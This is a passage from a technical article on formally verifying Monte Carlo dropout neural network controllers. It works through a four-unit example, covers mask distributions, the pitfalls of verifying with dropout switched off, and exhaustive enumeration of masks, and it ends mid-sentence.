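# Verifying Monte Carlo dropout controllers over distributions of dropout masks

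## Dropout controllers and the random masks inside them

A Monte Carlo dropout controller is a neural network that chooses actions for a machine or a simulated system. It switches off a random part of itself each time it computes an action, so the same sensor reading can lead to different actions. Verifying such a controller means proving, or estimating with a stated margin of error, the probability that the system stays within acceptable states. This work combines two fields that developed mostly separately. One is the formal verification of neural networks, much of which treats the network as a fixed function. The other is research on dropout, a training technique from 2012 that researchers later used to estimate uncertainty.

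Each unit in a neural network layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. This function is often the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights. In a controller, the input is the state (a position, a speed, perhaps a camera image) of the system being controlled, called the plant, and the output is an action such as a steering angle.

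If the state at time $t$ is $x_t$, the controller is $\pi$ and the plant is $f$, then the next state is

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t)).$$

In the closed loop, the controller's action changes the state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, say this loop is why methods built for image classifiers do not carry over directly. A controller partly determines which states it will meet later, so errors that are harmless at each step can add up to a collision.

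### What dropout does in training

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a large network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Each time the network sees a training example, every hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) drops out with probability 0.5. A unit can then no longer rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to compute something useful whichever other units are present. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best earlier result for a plain network without special tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units and limiting the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a random fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about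 110.

In symbols, let $h_i$ be the output of hidden unit $i$ and let $q$ be the keep probability. Dropout replaces $h_i$ by

$$\tilde h_i=\frac{m_i}{q}\,h_i,\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } q\\ 0 & \text{with probability } d=1-q\end{cases}$$

with a separate draw for each unit. The list $m=(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ is the dropout mask. Once the mask is fixed nothing random remains, and what is left is an ordinary deterministic network, the subnetwork belonging to that mask.

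The factor $1/q$ compensates for the missing units. Since $m_i/q$ equals 1 on average, the next layer receives on average what it would receive with dropout off. The original papers put the correction elsewhere: Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, leave the kept units unscaled during training and multiply the weights by the keep probability afterwards. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the two conventions have the same effect. (The letters are a trap, though. Srivastava and colleagues write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, Labach and colleagues for the probability of dropping it.)

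With $n$ droppable units there are $2^n$ masks, and so up to $2^n$ subnetworks, all sharing one set of weights. Four units give 16 masks and twenty give 1,048,576. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech network with four hidden layers of 4,000 units each, and the number of masks over those units has 4,817 digits. Training uses only a tiny fraction of the masks, so most of the possible subnetworks have never run, and any good behaviour they have comes from sharing weights with the ones that have.

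### Leaving dropout on

After training, practitioners usually switch dropout off, keep every unit, and use the average scaling. Hinton and colleagues called the result the "mean network". In a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs, its squared error is smaller than the average squared error of the individual subnetworks, which they gave as a reason to prefer it. In deeper networks, the mean network only approximates the average over subnetworks, because applying a ReLU to an average does not generally give the average of the ReLU's outputs, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the approximation works well in practice.

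Monte Carlo dropout departs from this practice. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes it as keeping dropout on when the trained network is in use and drawing a fresh mask for every pass. In the procedure Labach and colleagues describe, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, the network runs $T$ times on the same input with $T$ different masks. The mean of the outputs is the answer, and their variance indicates how uncertain the network is. The proposal included a Bayesian justification, in which the random masks represent uncertainty about the weights. The method is also practical because it works with a network already trained with dropout and requires only the extra passes.

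A controller's behavior depends on how it uses those $T$ outputs. If it acts on the output of one random pass, a single subnetwork determines the action at each step. If it acts on the mean of several passes, the action is still random, but the extremes partly cancel. If the passes serve only to measure the spread while a dropout-off network picks the action, the action is deterministic and only the alarm based on the spread is random. Researchers use the phrase "MC dropout" for all of these, so the label alone does not determine what a verifier would have to check.

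### Where such controllers are in use

Aircraft separation is the clearest example of random masks affecting which action is taken. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) used an open-source air traffic simulator where each aircraft runs the same network and chooses every 12 seconds whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 3 nautical miles. They trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on one simple layout of routes. They then added dropout to two hidden layers, with a drop rate of 0.2, and tested the network without further training on three layouts not used in training. At each decision, the dropout module runs five passes, counts how often each action comes up, and samples the final action in proportion to the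 counts.

Scores are the average number of aircraft that leave the sector without a conflict, over 50 simulations:

| Unseen layout | Network without the module | With the dropout module |
|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 27.21 |
| C | 25.69 | 30.00 |
| D | 23.48 | 26.20 |

That is a real improvement in the simulator, though an average over 50 runs is some way from a guarantee, and Guo and colleagues say themselves that they do not know whether it carries over to other tasks. There is also a curious feature of the selection rule. Drawing an action in proportion to five counts is the same as picking one of the five passes at random and doing what it did. Taken over all the randomness, the chosen action has exactly the distribution it would have had after one pass. The five passes show how divided the subnetworks are, but each decision still comes from one of them. (The authors' full system also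 adds noise to the state and takes a majority vote over five noisy copies, which does change the distribution.)

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, trained a dropout network to imitate a model predictive controller. Such a controller uses a model of the plant to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the resulting state. The network was meant to avoid the heavy computation of replanning 40 to 60 times a second. The tasks were swinging up a pole hinged to a cart and steering a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car at 5 metres per second from camera images. While driving, the network makes repeated passes on each input, and control returns to the planner if the outputs spread too widely.

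Reinforcement learning set the threshold for handing over, with a reward for every step on which the network kept driving. Without that reward, the best policy would have been to hand over immediately. When an obstacle absent from the training images appeared, the spread rose and the planner took over in time to avoid it. But Lee and colleagues also report that in the rally simulator the spread rose "far later than would be ideal", and that running enough passes for a good estimate takes too long if they run one after another. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) also studies steering, with dropout on the last three layers of a driving network in the CARLA simulator.

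Recent work also uses a wide spread to trigger a request for help. *Active Imitation Learning for Thermal- and Kernel-Aware LFM Inference* (2026) describes a network that controls when computing tasks move between the cores of a chip and queries a reference policy if the variance exceeds a threshold. In *When to ASK* (2026), the request goes to a language model.

It is unclear how much the random passes add to such a trigger. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared seven measures of uncertainty for deciding whether a robot should act or defer. The one that takes the least computation, the entropy of the network's ordinary output probabilities, needs only one pass. Monte Carlo dropout led to the same decision as this entropy at least 97.8% of the time, whatever the threshold. The comparison used one recognition task on which the network was right 63.5% of the time, so it does not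 rule out the method, but it suggests checking what the added randomness contributes before working to verify it.

Some systems use Monte Carlo dropout only during training, so they need no verification over masks. For example, the driving policies in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) use five random passes to compute part of the training reward, then run as ordinary single-pass networks.

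### A controller with four units

A very small controller is enough to show what the masks can do. The plant has a single number $x$ as its state, and the next state is

$$x'=1.5x+u,$$

where $u$ is the controller's action. Left alone, with $u=0$, the state grows by half at every step. The safe set is $0\le x\le 1$, so the controller has to keep pushing the state back down.

It has four hidden units, each computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is just $x$ inside the safe set. The output weights are $-0.48$, $-0.24$, $-0.24$ and $-0.20$, and each unit survives with keep probability $q=0.8$, independently of the others. Dividing the weights by 0.8 gives the push that each unit contributes when it is kept: 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25 times $x$. Write $S$ for the sum of these numbers over the kept units,

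$$S=0.6\,m_1+0.3\,m_2+0.3\,m_3+0.25\,m_4 .$$

Then the action is $u=-Sx$ and the closed loop is

$$x'=(1.5-S)\,x .$$

With dropout off, the unmodified weights sum to 1.16, so $x'=0.34x$. The state shrinks by about two thirds at every step, which looks very safe.

With dropout on, the multiplier depends on the mask. If all four units survive, $S=1.45$ and $x'=0.05x$, a stronger push than the network gives with dropout off. If only the first survives, $S=0.6$ and $x'=0.9x$, which keeps the state in the safe set. If only the second survives, $S=0.3$ and $x'=1.2x$, so a state of 1 moves to 1.2, outside the safe set. If every unit is dropped, $S=0$ and $x'=1.5x$, so any state above two thirds leaves the safe set in one step. The state never crosses the lower edge, because $S$ cannot exceed 1.45 and the multiplier therefore stays positive.

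The average of $S$ over all masks is $0.8\times1.45=1.16$, the same as the dropout-off value. The scaling therefore matches the average action, as intended, but some masks can still fail.

### What a deterministic verifier proves

A deterministic verifier is a program that proves a statement about a fixed network for every input in a region. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put the task in a standard form, which is to show that $F(x)>0$ for all $x$ in a box $\mathcal B$, where $F$ is a function built from the network, the plant and the safety condition. A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. For the upper edge of the safe set, $F(x)=1-x'$. Testing cannot establish that $F$ is positive throughout the box, because the box holds infinitely many states. The verifier instead computes a provable lower bound on $F$ over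 the box. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again on each. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight; the upper limit does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. The true outputs always lie inside the final interval, but that interval may be much too wide.

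The four-unit controller with dropout off shows how wide the interval bounds can be. For $x\in[0,1]$, each hidden unit lies in $[0,1]$ and the action in $[-1.16,0]$. The term $1.5x$ lies in $[0,1.5]$, so interval arithmetic puts the next state in $[-1.16,\,1.5]$, while the true range is $[0,\,0.34]$. The bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the $x$ in the plant and the $x$ in the controller as independent, which allows a state of 1 to be paired with the action for a state of 0.

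Splitting $[0,1]$ into two boxes fixes the upper bound but not the lower one. The next state is at most 0.75 on $[0,0.5]$ and at most $1.5-0.58=0.92$ on $[0.5,1]$, so both boxes stay below the upper edge of the safe set. But on any box $[0,b]$ the lower bound is $-1.16b$, which is negative however small $b$ is. Tools such as alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, therefore use bounds that are linear in $x$ as well as constant ones. Linear bounds are enough here without splitting, because the ReLU is the identity on $[0,1]$. The action is exactly $-1.16x$ and the next state is exactly $0.34x$, which is inside the safe set for every starting state.

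This proof is valid for the dropout-off network, but that network is not one of the sixteen that run when dropout is on, because no choice of kept units makes $S$ equal to 1.16. The same verifier would also work on each of those sixteen networks separately. For the mask that drops every unit, it would return the counterexample $x=1$, where the next state is 1.5.

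## Stating exactly what is random and what is claimed

A verifier can return a verdict for each of the sixteen subnetworks, but calculating a probability of safety from those verdicts also requires specifying which output the plant receives, whether the controller draws a new mask at every step, and what event the probability refers to. The same weights can fail 2% of the time under one set of choices and never under another.

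### Which action the plant receives

At $x=1$ the next state is $1.5-S$, so the four-unit controller stays in the safe set exactly when its push $S$ is at least 0.5. If it acts on a single pass, it fails with probability 0.0208 (derived in the next section). If it acts on the mean of two passes with independent masks, it fails when the two pushes sum to less than 1. Adding the probabilities of all such pairs of masks gives about 0.0045.

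Averaging helps here overall, but not for every pair of masks. The mask that drops every unit has a push of 0. Averaging it with a mask whose push is 0.9 gives a mean push of 0.45, and the state leaves the safe set, although the second mask alone would have kept it inside.

As the number of passes grows, the mean converges to $-1.16x$, the dropout-off action, and the failures disappear. But a proof about this limit does not cover a controller that runs two passes. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify Monte Carlo dropout networks, among others, and say their guarantees hold for the true average, "as opposed to a fixed set of sampled weights". Such a guarantee could correctly rule out failures for the exact average of the four-unit controller, even though the two-pass version fails in about one decision in 220 at $x=1$.

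For discrete actions, the controller's choice can also depend on whether it averages scores or probabilities. Such a network usually produces a raw score for each action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose there are three equally likely masks, and "brake" scores 8 points higher than "coast" under one and 2 points lower under the other two. If the controller averages the scores first, "brake" is ahead by 4/3, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.79, so the car brakes. If it applies softmax first and then averages, the probability of braking is 0.41 and the car coasts. Berrada and colleagues average after softmax because Bayesian networks make their predictions that way.

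A controller can also take the most likely action. Michelmore and colleagues divide steering angles into intervals a tenth of a unit wide and execute the most likely interval. They give the example of a car that is equally likely to steer left or right around an obstacle in the middle of the road. The mean of those angles steers the car into the obstacle, so averaging can produce an unsafe action even when every subnetwork's action is safe. This cannot happen with the four-unit controller because its safe pushes form a single interval, which also contains the mean of any two safe pushes.

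Michelmore and colleagues note that their executed action is deterministic. That is true if the controller knows the exact ranking of the actions over all masks. If it finds the winner by counting a few passes, the winner is random as well. To see by how much, sort the four-unit controller's pushes at $x=1$ into "sufficient" and "too weak". A vote over three passes goes to "too weak" with probability

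$$3\,(0.0208)^2(0.9792)+(0.0208)^3\approx 0.0013 .$$

### All states at once, or each state separately

"The controller is safe with probability 0.98 on this set of states" has two readings. Let $X$ be the set of states, and call a mask safe at $x$ if the action it produces there leads to a safe next state. The two candidates are

$$P_{\text{all}}=\Pr_m\big(m\text{ is safe at every }x\in X\big),\qquad P_{\text{each}}=\inf_{x\in X}\Pr_m\big(m\text{ is safe at }x\big).$$

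To get $P_{\text{all}}$, draw one mask and test it on every state. To get $P_{\text{each}}$, fix a state, compute the probability that a random mask is safe there, and then take the worst state. (The symbol inf is the minimum, or the value that the probabilities approach if no state attains it.)

$P_{\text{all}}$ is never larger than $P_{\text{each}}$. For any state $x_0$ in $X$, a mask that is safe at every state is also safe at $x_0$, so $P_{\text{all}}\le\Pr_m(m\text{ is safe at }x_0)$. Since this holds for every $x_0$, it holds for the worst one, where the right-hand side is $P_{\text{each}}$.

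The gap can be large. Take two states and two equally likely masks:

| | State $a$ | State $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask 1, probability 0.5 | unsafe | safe |
| Mask 2, probability 0.5 | safe | unsafe |

Neither mask is safe at both states, so $P_{\text{all}}=0$. At each state, one of the two masks is safe, so $P_{\text{each}}=0.5$. With a hundred equally likely masks, each unsafe at a different state, $P_{\text{all}}=0$ and $P_{\text{each}}=0.99$.

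For the four-unit controller on $[0,1]$, both probabilities equal $1-0.0208=0.9792$, so there is no gap. The controller's next state is a positive multiple of $x$, so $x=1$ is the worst state for every mask, and a mask that is safe there is safe on the whole interval. The same argument works for any controller whose masks share a worst state, but there is no reason to expect a network that steers from camera images to have this property.

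In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) chose $P_{\text{all}}$. Their networks have random weights instead of random masks, and their input set typically surrounds one test point. They wanted the probability that a network, sampled once, stays safe under every small change to that point. This extends the property that verifiers prove for deterministic networks. It also suits their method, in which they look for regions of weights where every network is safe on the whole input set and add up the probability of those regions. They also state the inequality above.

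Berrada and colleagues chose the other order, asking only that the distribution of outputs at each input meet the requirement. They argue that in practice a Bayesian network predicts by averaging over its weights, so nobody relies on one sampled network being right at every input. They call their choice the "less restrictive and more practical setting".

The right choice depends on the dropout controller. If the controller draws a fresh mask for each decision, the state is already fixed when the mask is drawn, so $P_{\text{each}}$ is the natural guarantee for that decision. $P_{\text{all}}$ is still a valid lower bound, but it may be very pessimistic.

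### Fresh masks and held masks

If the controller holds one mask for a whole run, $P_{\text{each}}$ can be misleading. The mask influences which states come up later, so the state and the mask are no longer independent. For example, if a plant alternates between states $a$ and $b$ in the table, any held mask is unsafe at one of the first two steps, even though $P_{\text{each}}$ is 0.5. $P_{\text{all}}$ avoids this problem because a mask that is safe at every state in $X$ stays safe as long as the run stays in $X$.

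Standard software redraws the mask by default. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.dropout* specifies an independent choice of zeroed elements for each forward call. To hold a mask, the programmer has to store and reapply it, or control the random number generator. A programmer can also hold a mask by accident, by resetting the generator to the same seed before every decision. The later section on whole runs covers how much the two schemes differ over many steps.

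### Probabilities, averages and agreement

Many specifications concern an average. For example, Berrada and colleagues bound the average softmax probability that a network assigns to a label when the input is unlike its training data. This is sensible for a classifier that reports the average, but an average can hide rare failures. At $x=1$, the four-unit controller's average next state is 0.34, far below the limit of 1, yet 2.08% of draws leave the safe set.

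If a quantity cannot be negative, Markov's inequality says that the probability that it exceeds $a$ is at most its average divided by $a$. For the next state at $x=1$, this gives a failure probability of at most 0.34, which is about sixteen times the actual probability. Wicker and colleagues use a similar relation in the other direction. For outputs that cannot be negative, if "safe" means that an output exceeds $a$, then $a\,P_{\text{all}}$ is a lower bound on the output's average at every input.

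The failure probability is exactly the average of a cost that equals 1 when the next state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. So a method for bounding averages, such as the Lagrange multiplier method of Berrada and colleagues, can bound this probability if it can handle a cost that jumps between 0 and 1.

Some probabilities over masks do not measure safety. Michelmore and colleagues define "real-time decision confidence" as the probability that a randomly drawn network's output lies within a chosen distance of the action the car executes. Suppose the four-unit controller executes the exact mean, $-1.16$ at $x=1$, and the chosen distance is 0.3. The masks within that distance have pushes of 0.9, 1.15, 1.2 or 1.45, and their total probability is 0.768. The decision confidence is therefore only 0.768, even though the executed action is certain to be safe. Confidence can also be high when the action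 is unsafe, because subnetworks that make the same error will agree on a bad action.

Their other measure is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole run. The policy is deterministic, so only the traffic, the weather and whatever else the simulator randomizes vary between runs. Two percentages for the same controller can therefore refer to different sources of randomness, and a reader can tell which only if the source is stated.

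### Verifying the network with dropout switched off

The easiest mistake is to verify the network with dropout turned off and then claim the result for the random controller. This can happen by accident because of how networks are passed to verifiers.

Engineers often save a trained network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for moving networks between programs. The ONNX project's *Dropout* specification gives the operator an optional input named `training_mode`, which is false by default. When it is false, the operator ignores the drop rate and returns its input unchanged, and any mask it outputs is all ones. Versions 1 and 6 of the operator instead had a test-mode setting that was off by default, so a file that did not set it described random dropout.

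The same applies to verifiers. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes a common input format for verification tools, which combines an ONNX network with a property to prove. Dropout is a supported operator, but properties have the form "for every input in this set, $\nu(x)$ lies in that set", where $\nu$ is a single fixed function. This form cannot express a random layer, so a dropout node can only be read as the identity.

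The documentation of individual tools supports the same conclusion. According to *Custom Operators*, the bound-computing library auto_LiRPA parses operators through ONNX, and the verifier Marabou derives its constraints from an ONNX file. MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness* accepts ONNX or PyTorch files and returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven" for each box of inputs. It cannot return a result such as "safe under 97.92% of masks". This is not a defect, because the tools are designed to prove properties of the function in the file.

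The same substitution happens outside verification. Burn, a machine learning library that converts ONNX files into code, replaces a dropout node with a line that copies the input to the output, and ignores any drop rate the file supplies. PyTorch's dropout function returns its input unchanged outside training mode, according to C++ code quoted in the forum thread *Dropout internal implementation*.

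For the four-unit controller, the earlier proof about the dropout-off network would then be mistaken for proof that the failure probability is zero, when the running controller's is 0.0208 at $x=1$. An error check inside the verifier may not catch this. Marabou can compare its own evaluation of a network with an ordinary ONNX evaluation, but the two will agree if both use a file without active dropout. A better test is to run the exported file and the deployed controller several dozen times on one input. If only the deployed controller's output varies, the file has lost its randomness.

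The repair is to remove the dropout layer and put a mask into the weights. For a given mask $m$, this means multiplying the outgoing weights of unit $i$ by $m_i/q$ and saving the result as an ordinary network. In the running example, the mask that keeps only the first unit changes the output weights to $-0.6$, 0, 0 and 0, and any of these tools can check that subnetwork. The division by $q$ is easy to forget, but without it the four pushes would be 0.48, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.20, and the calculated failure probability at $x=1$ would be 0.104, five times the true value.

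### When units, layers or inputs share randomness

The drop rate alone does not determine the distribution of masks. Image networks often use channel dropout, which zeroes whole channels. A channel is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it moves over the image. In Debian's copy of PyTorch's *dropout.py*, the one-dimensional version makes one random choice for each channel of each input. For an image layer with 64 channels of 400 numbers each, channel dropout makes 64 random choices per input, while ordinary dropout makes 25,600.

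Using fewer coins reduces the number of possible masks but does not make the controller safer. Suppose units 2, 3 and 4 of the running example formed one channel and shared a coin, still with keep probability 0.8. The average push would remain 1.16. At $x=1$ the controller would fail only if both coins came up "drop". The probability of this is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, nearly twice the failure probability with four separate coins, because the three smaller units would always be dropped together and none could compensate for the loss of another.

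If several layers use dropout, the mask is the combined list for all of them, and the number of possible masks is $2^{n_1+n_2+\cdots}$, where $n_1,n_2,\dots$ are the numbers of coins in the layers. The drop rates may differ. Michelmore and colleagues let training tune the rates of their three dropout layers, and these settled at 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08. With independent coins, a mask that keeps $k_\ell$ units and drops $n_\ell-k_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ has probability

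$$\prod_{\ell} q_\ell^{\,k_\ell}\,(1-q_\ell)^{\,n_\ell-k_\ell}.$$

Berrada and colleagues also assume independence between layers. If a program reuses one mask in two layers, this product is wrong.

Programmers often compute $K$ passes by stacking $K$ copies of one observation into a batch, the group of inputs that a network processes in one call. That works if every copy gets its own mask, as it does in PyTorch. Apache MXNet, an older library, has one setting that keeps dropout on after training and another, for "variational" dropout, that lists the axes along which entries share a mask. If the batch axis is listed, all $K$ copies pass through the same subnetwork, so their outputs have zero spread, which looks like perfect confidence. The mean of two passes then fails with probability 0.0208 again, instead of 0.0045.

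Sharing a mask also matters when the batch holds several vehicles. Suppose two copies of the running plant are both at $x=1$. They fail together with probability $0.0208^2\approx0.0004$ if they use separate masks and 0.0208 if they share one. Each copy's own failure probability is 0.0208 in both cases.

### A template for a complete claim

A claim that another engineer could check needs an entry in every row of this table.

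| What to state | Entry for the four-unit controller |
|---|---|
| States covered | every $x$ in $[0,1]$ |
| Plant, and any randomness in it | $x'=1.5x+u$, no noise |
| Mask law | four independent coins, keep probability 0.8 |
| Scaling | kept outputs multiplied by $1/0.8=1.25$ |
| Lifetime of a mask | a fresh mask for each decision |
| Executed action | the output of one pass |
| Event and number of steps | $0\le x'\le1$ after one step |
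| Order of the quantifiers | for each state, a probability over masks |
| Kind of bound | certified, or statistical with its probability of error |

With $\pi_m(x)$ for the action under mask $m$, and a certified bound, the entries combine into

$$\text{for every }x\in[0,1]:\qquad \Pr_m\big(0\le 1.5x+\pi_m(x)\le 1\big)\;\ge\;0.9792 .$$

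## Computing the safety probability by checking every mask

The figure 0.9792 comes from the most direct method available: list every mask, check whether its subnetwork is safe, and add up the probabilities of the safe ones. For a controller with $n$ droppable units at a fixed state $x$,

$$P(x)=\sum_{m\in\{0,1\}^n}\Pr(m)\,\mathbf 1[\,m\text{ is safe at }x\,],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With independent coins, a mask that keeps $k$ units has probability $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$.

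A single state needs no verifier. For each mask, a program runs the subnetwork once, passes the action to the plant model and looks at the next state. Here is the whole calculation for the four-unit controller at $x=1$, where a mask is safe if $S\ge0.5$:

| Mask $m_1m_2m_3m_4$ | Push $S$ | Next state | Probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.4096 | yes |
| 1110 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.1024 | yes |
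| 1101 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.1024 | yes |
| 1011 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.1024 | yes |
| 0111 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.1024 | yes |
| 1100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 1010 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 1001 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 0110 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 0101 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 0011 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.0256 | yes |
| 1000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.0064 | yes |
| 0100 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.0064 | **no** |
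| 0010 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.0064 | **no** |
| 0001 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.0064 | **no** |
| 0000 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.0016 | **no** |

A mask is safe if it keeps the first unit or at least two of the other three. It therefore fails if it drops the first unit, which has probability 0.2, and keeps at most one of the other three, which has probability $0.2^3+3(0.8)(0.2)^2=0.104$. The probability of failure is $0.2\times0.104=0.0208$. A quarter of the masks fail, but they have only about 2% of the probability because each unit is more likely to be kept than dropped.

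### A region of states

Checking a region of states takes one call to a deterministic verifier for each of the $2^n$ subnetworks. On $[0,1]$, a verifier can prove twelve of the sixteen subnetworks safe and give the counterexample $x=1$ for the other four. The probabilities of the twelve safe subnetworks add up to 0.9792. This is $P_{\text{all}}$, and it also equals $P_{\text{each}}$ because every mask has its worst state at $x=1$.

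Verifiers sometimes run out of time on a mask, but the results for the other masks still bound $P_{\text{all}}$. The total probability of the masks proven safe is a certified lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the masks with counterexamples is an upper bound. For example, if the verifier timed out on mask 1001, $P_{\text{all}}$ would lie between 0.9536 and 0.9792.

When a controller's masks fail in different places, dividing the region into cells gives a better bound on $P_{\text{each}}$. Each cell has a total probability of masks proven safe on it, and the bound is the smallest of these totals. In the earlier example with two states and two masks, this gives 0.5 instead of 0. The method takes $2^n$ verifier calls per cell.

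Twenty units already mean 1,048,576 calls, or about twelve days at one second per call. Starting with the most probable masks helps a little. With $q=0.8$, the masks that drop at most eight of the twenty units make up a quarter of the list and hold 99% of the probability. If all of them turn out to be safe, three days are enough to certify 0.99. (Proving whole groups of masks safe in one call is the subject of the next section.)

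### An experiment with a million masks

*An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) evaluates all $2^{20}$ masks of small networks to test how well weight scaling approximates the true average over subnetworks. Weight scaling is the usual way of running a network with dropout off. Earlier comparisons had estimated the true average from random masks, which added sampling noise.

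Their networks had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and a single output between 0 and 1. They trained 50 networks with different settings on each of seven yes-or-no tasks: telling apart four pairs of handwritten digits and two pairs of forest types, and deciding whether a point lies inside a diamond. They then ran every test example through every subnetwork, using about 367 million subnetworks in total. They applied dropout only to the hidden layers, partly because input units usually have a different keep probability, so including them would have meant weighting the masks unequally in the average.

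The predictions can naturally be averaged in two ways. One is to average the raw scores and then convert the result to a probability, which amounts to a geometric mean of the predictions. The other is to take the arithmetic mean of the output probabilities. Weight scaling approximated the geometric mean closely, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in test error between weight scaling and the exact geometric mean on any of the seven tasks. The choice between the two exact averages mattered somewhat more. Their error rates rarely differed by more than 20% in relative terms, except on the diamond task, and never by more than 0.75 percentage points.

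All of this concerned test error, not safety. Two averages can agree closely while a small share of the masks gives terrible outputs, as the four-unit controller shows. Warde-Farley and colleagues could have used the same million passes to compute the share of masks that misclassified each test example, which is the kind of sum a safety claim needs, but they compared only the averages. They also worked with individual test points, so they needed no verifier.

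### Making enumeration cheaper

The number of masks depends on the number of coins, and even a large network can have few coins. If only the last layers use dropout, as in the driving network of Michelmore and colleagues, the earlier layers produce the same output under every mask and need only one run per state. A verifier can also compute its bounds for those layers once and reuse them. Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Dropout*, use far fewer coins. They make one random choice per layer, which either applies the layer's learned scaling factors or replaces them all with 1. They did this to reduce the number of random number generators on a chip, but it also means that a ten-layer network has only 1,024 versions to check.

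Subnetworks also share arithmetic, so each pass can be computed from the previous one. In *MC-CIM*, Shukla, Nasrin and colleagues (2021) designed a memory chip that runs Monte Carlo dropout this way, adding the contributions of units that return and subtracting those of units that drop out. For a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs and 100 random masks, this needed about 52% of the usual multiplications and additions. Putting the masks in a good order first reduced that to about 20%.

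A program that visits every mask can save more work by changing only one unit at a time. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (Dhayalkar, 2025) represents the masks as corners of a hypercube, with an edge between any two that differ in one unit. A Gray code is a route along these edges that visits every corner once. In the running example, it could start 0000, 0001, 0011, 0010, 0110, and $S$ would go 0, 0.25, 0.55, 0.30, 0.60, with one addition or subtraction at each step. This saves work on the weighted sums straight after the dropout layer, but the program must still recompute any later ReLU layers.

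The largest saving comes from noticing that different masks can have the same effect. The sixteen masks in the table give only ten distinct values of $S$. To exploit this, go through the units one at a time and store the probability of each partial sum instead of each mask. If $a_i$ is the push of unit $i$ and $p_i(s)$ is the probability that the first $i$ units contribute a total of $s$, then

$$p_i(s)=d\,p_{i-1}(s)+q\,p_{i-1}(s-a_i),\qquad p_0(0)=1.$$

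The first term covers the case where unit $i$ drops out, and the second the case where it stays. After three units, the eight masks give only five distinct sums (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2). Two masks give the sum 0.6, one keeping only the first unit and the other keeping only the second and third, so its probability is $0.032+0.128=0.160$. After the fourth unit, the sums below 0.5 are 0, 0.25 and 0.30, with probabilities 0.0016, 0.0064 and 0.0128, which again add up to 0.0208.

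This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem through a table of smaller ones. Because every push is positive, a mask is safe once its partial sum reaches 0.5, however the remaining coins land. A single entry can therefore stand for all such sums, which shortens the table further, so it never has more than four entries.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same idea to turn a single threshold neuron into a decision diagram, a graph that branches on one input at a time and merges paths that give the same output for every setting of the remaining inputs. For arbitrary weights, the diagram needs on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 40 units, that is about a million nodes, compared with about a trillion masks. With moderately sized integer weights, the method can handle neurons with hundreds of inputs.

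### Why no shortcut works for every network

Merging helps only when sums are equal, which rarely happens with arbitrary weights. Even for one dropout layer followed by a linear output, computing the failure probability exactly is at least as hard as a well-known counting problem.

The knapsack counting problem gives $n$ items with whole-number weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and a capacity $T$, and asks how many subsets of the items weigh at most $T$. To turn it into a dropout problem, keep the plant $x'=1.5x+u$, start at $x=1$, consider only the upper edge of the safe set, and set the keep probability to 0.5. Give unit $i$ the push

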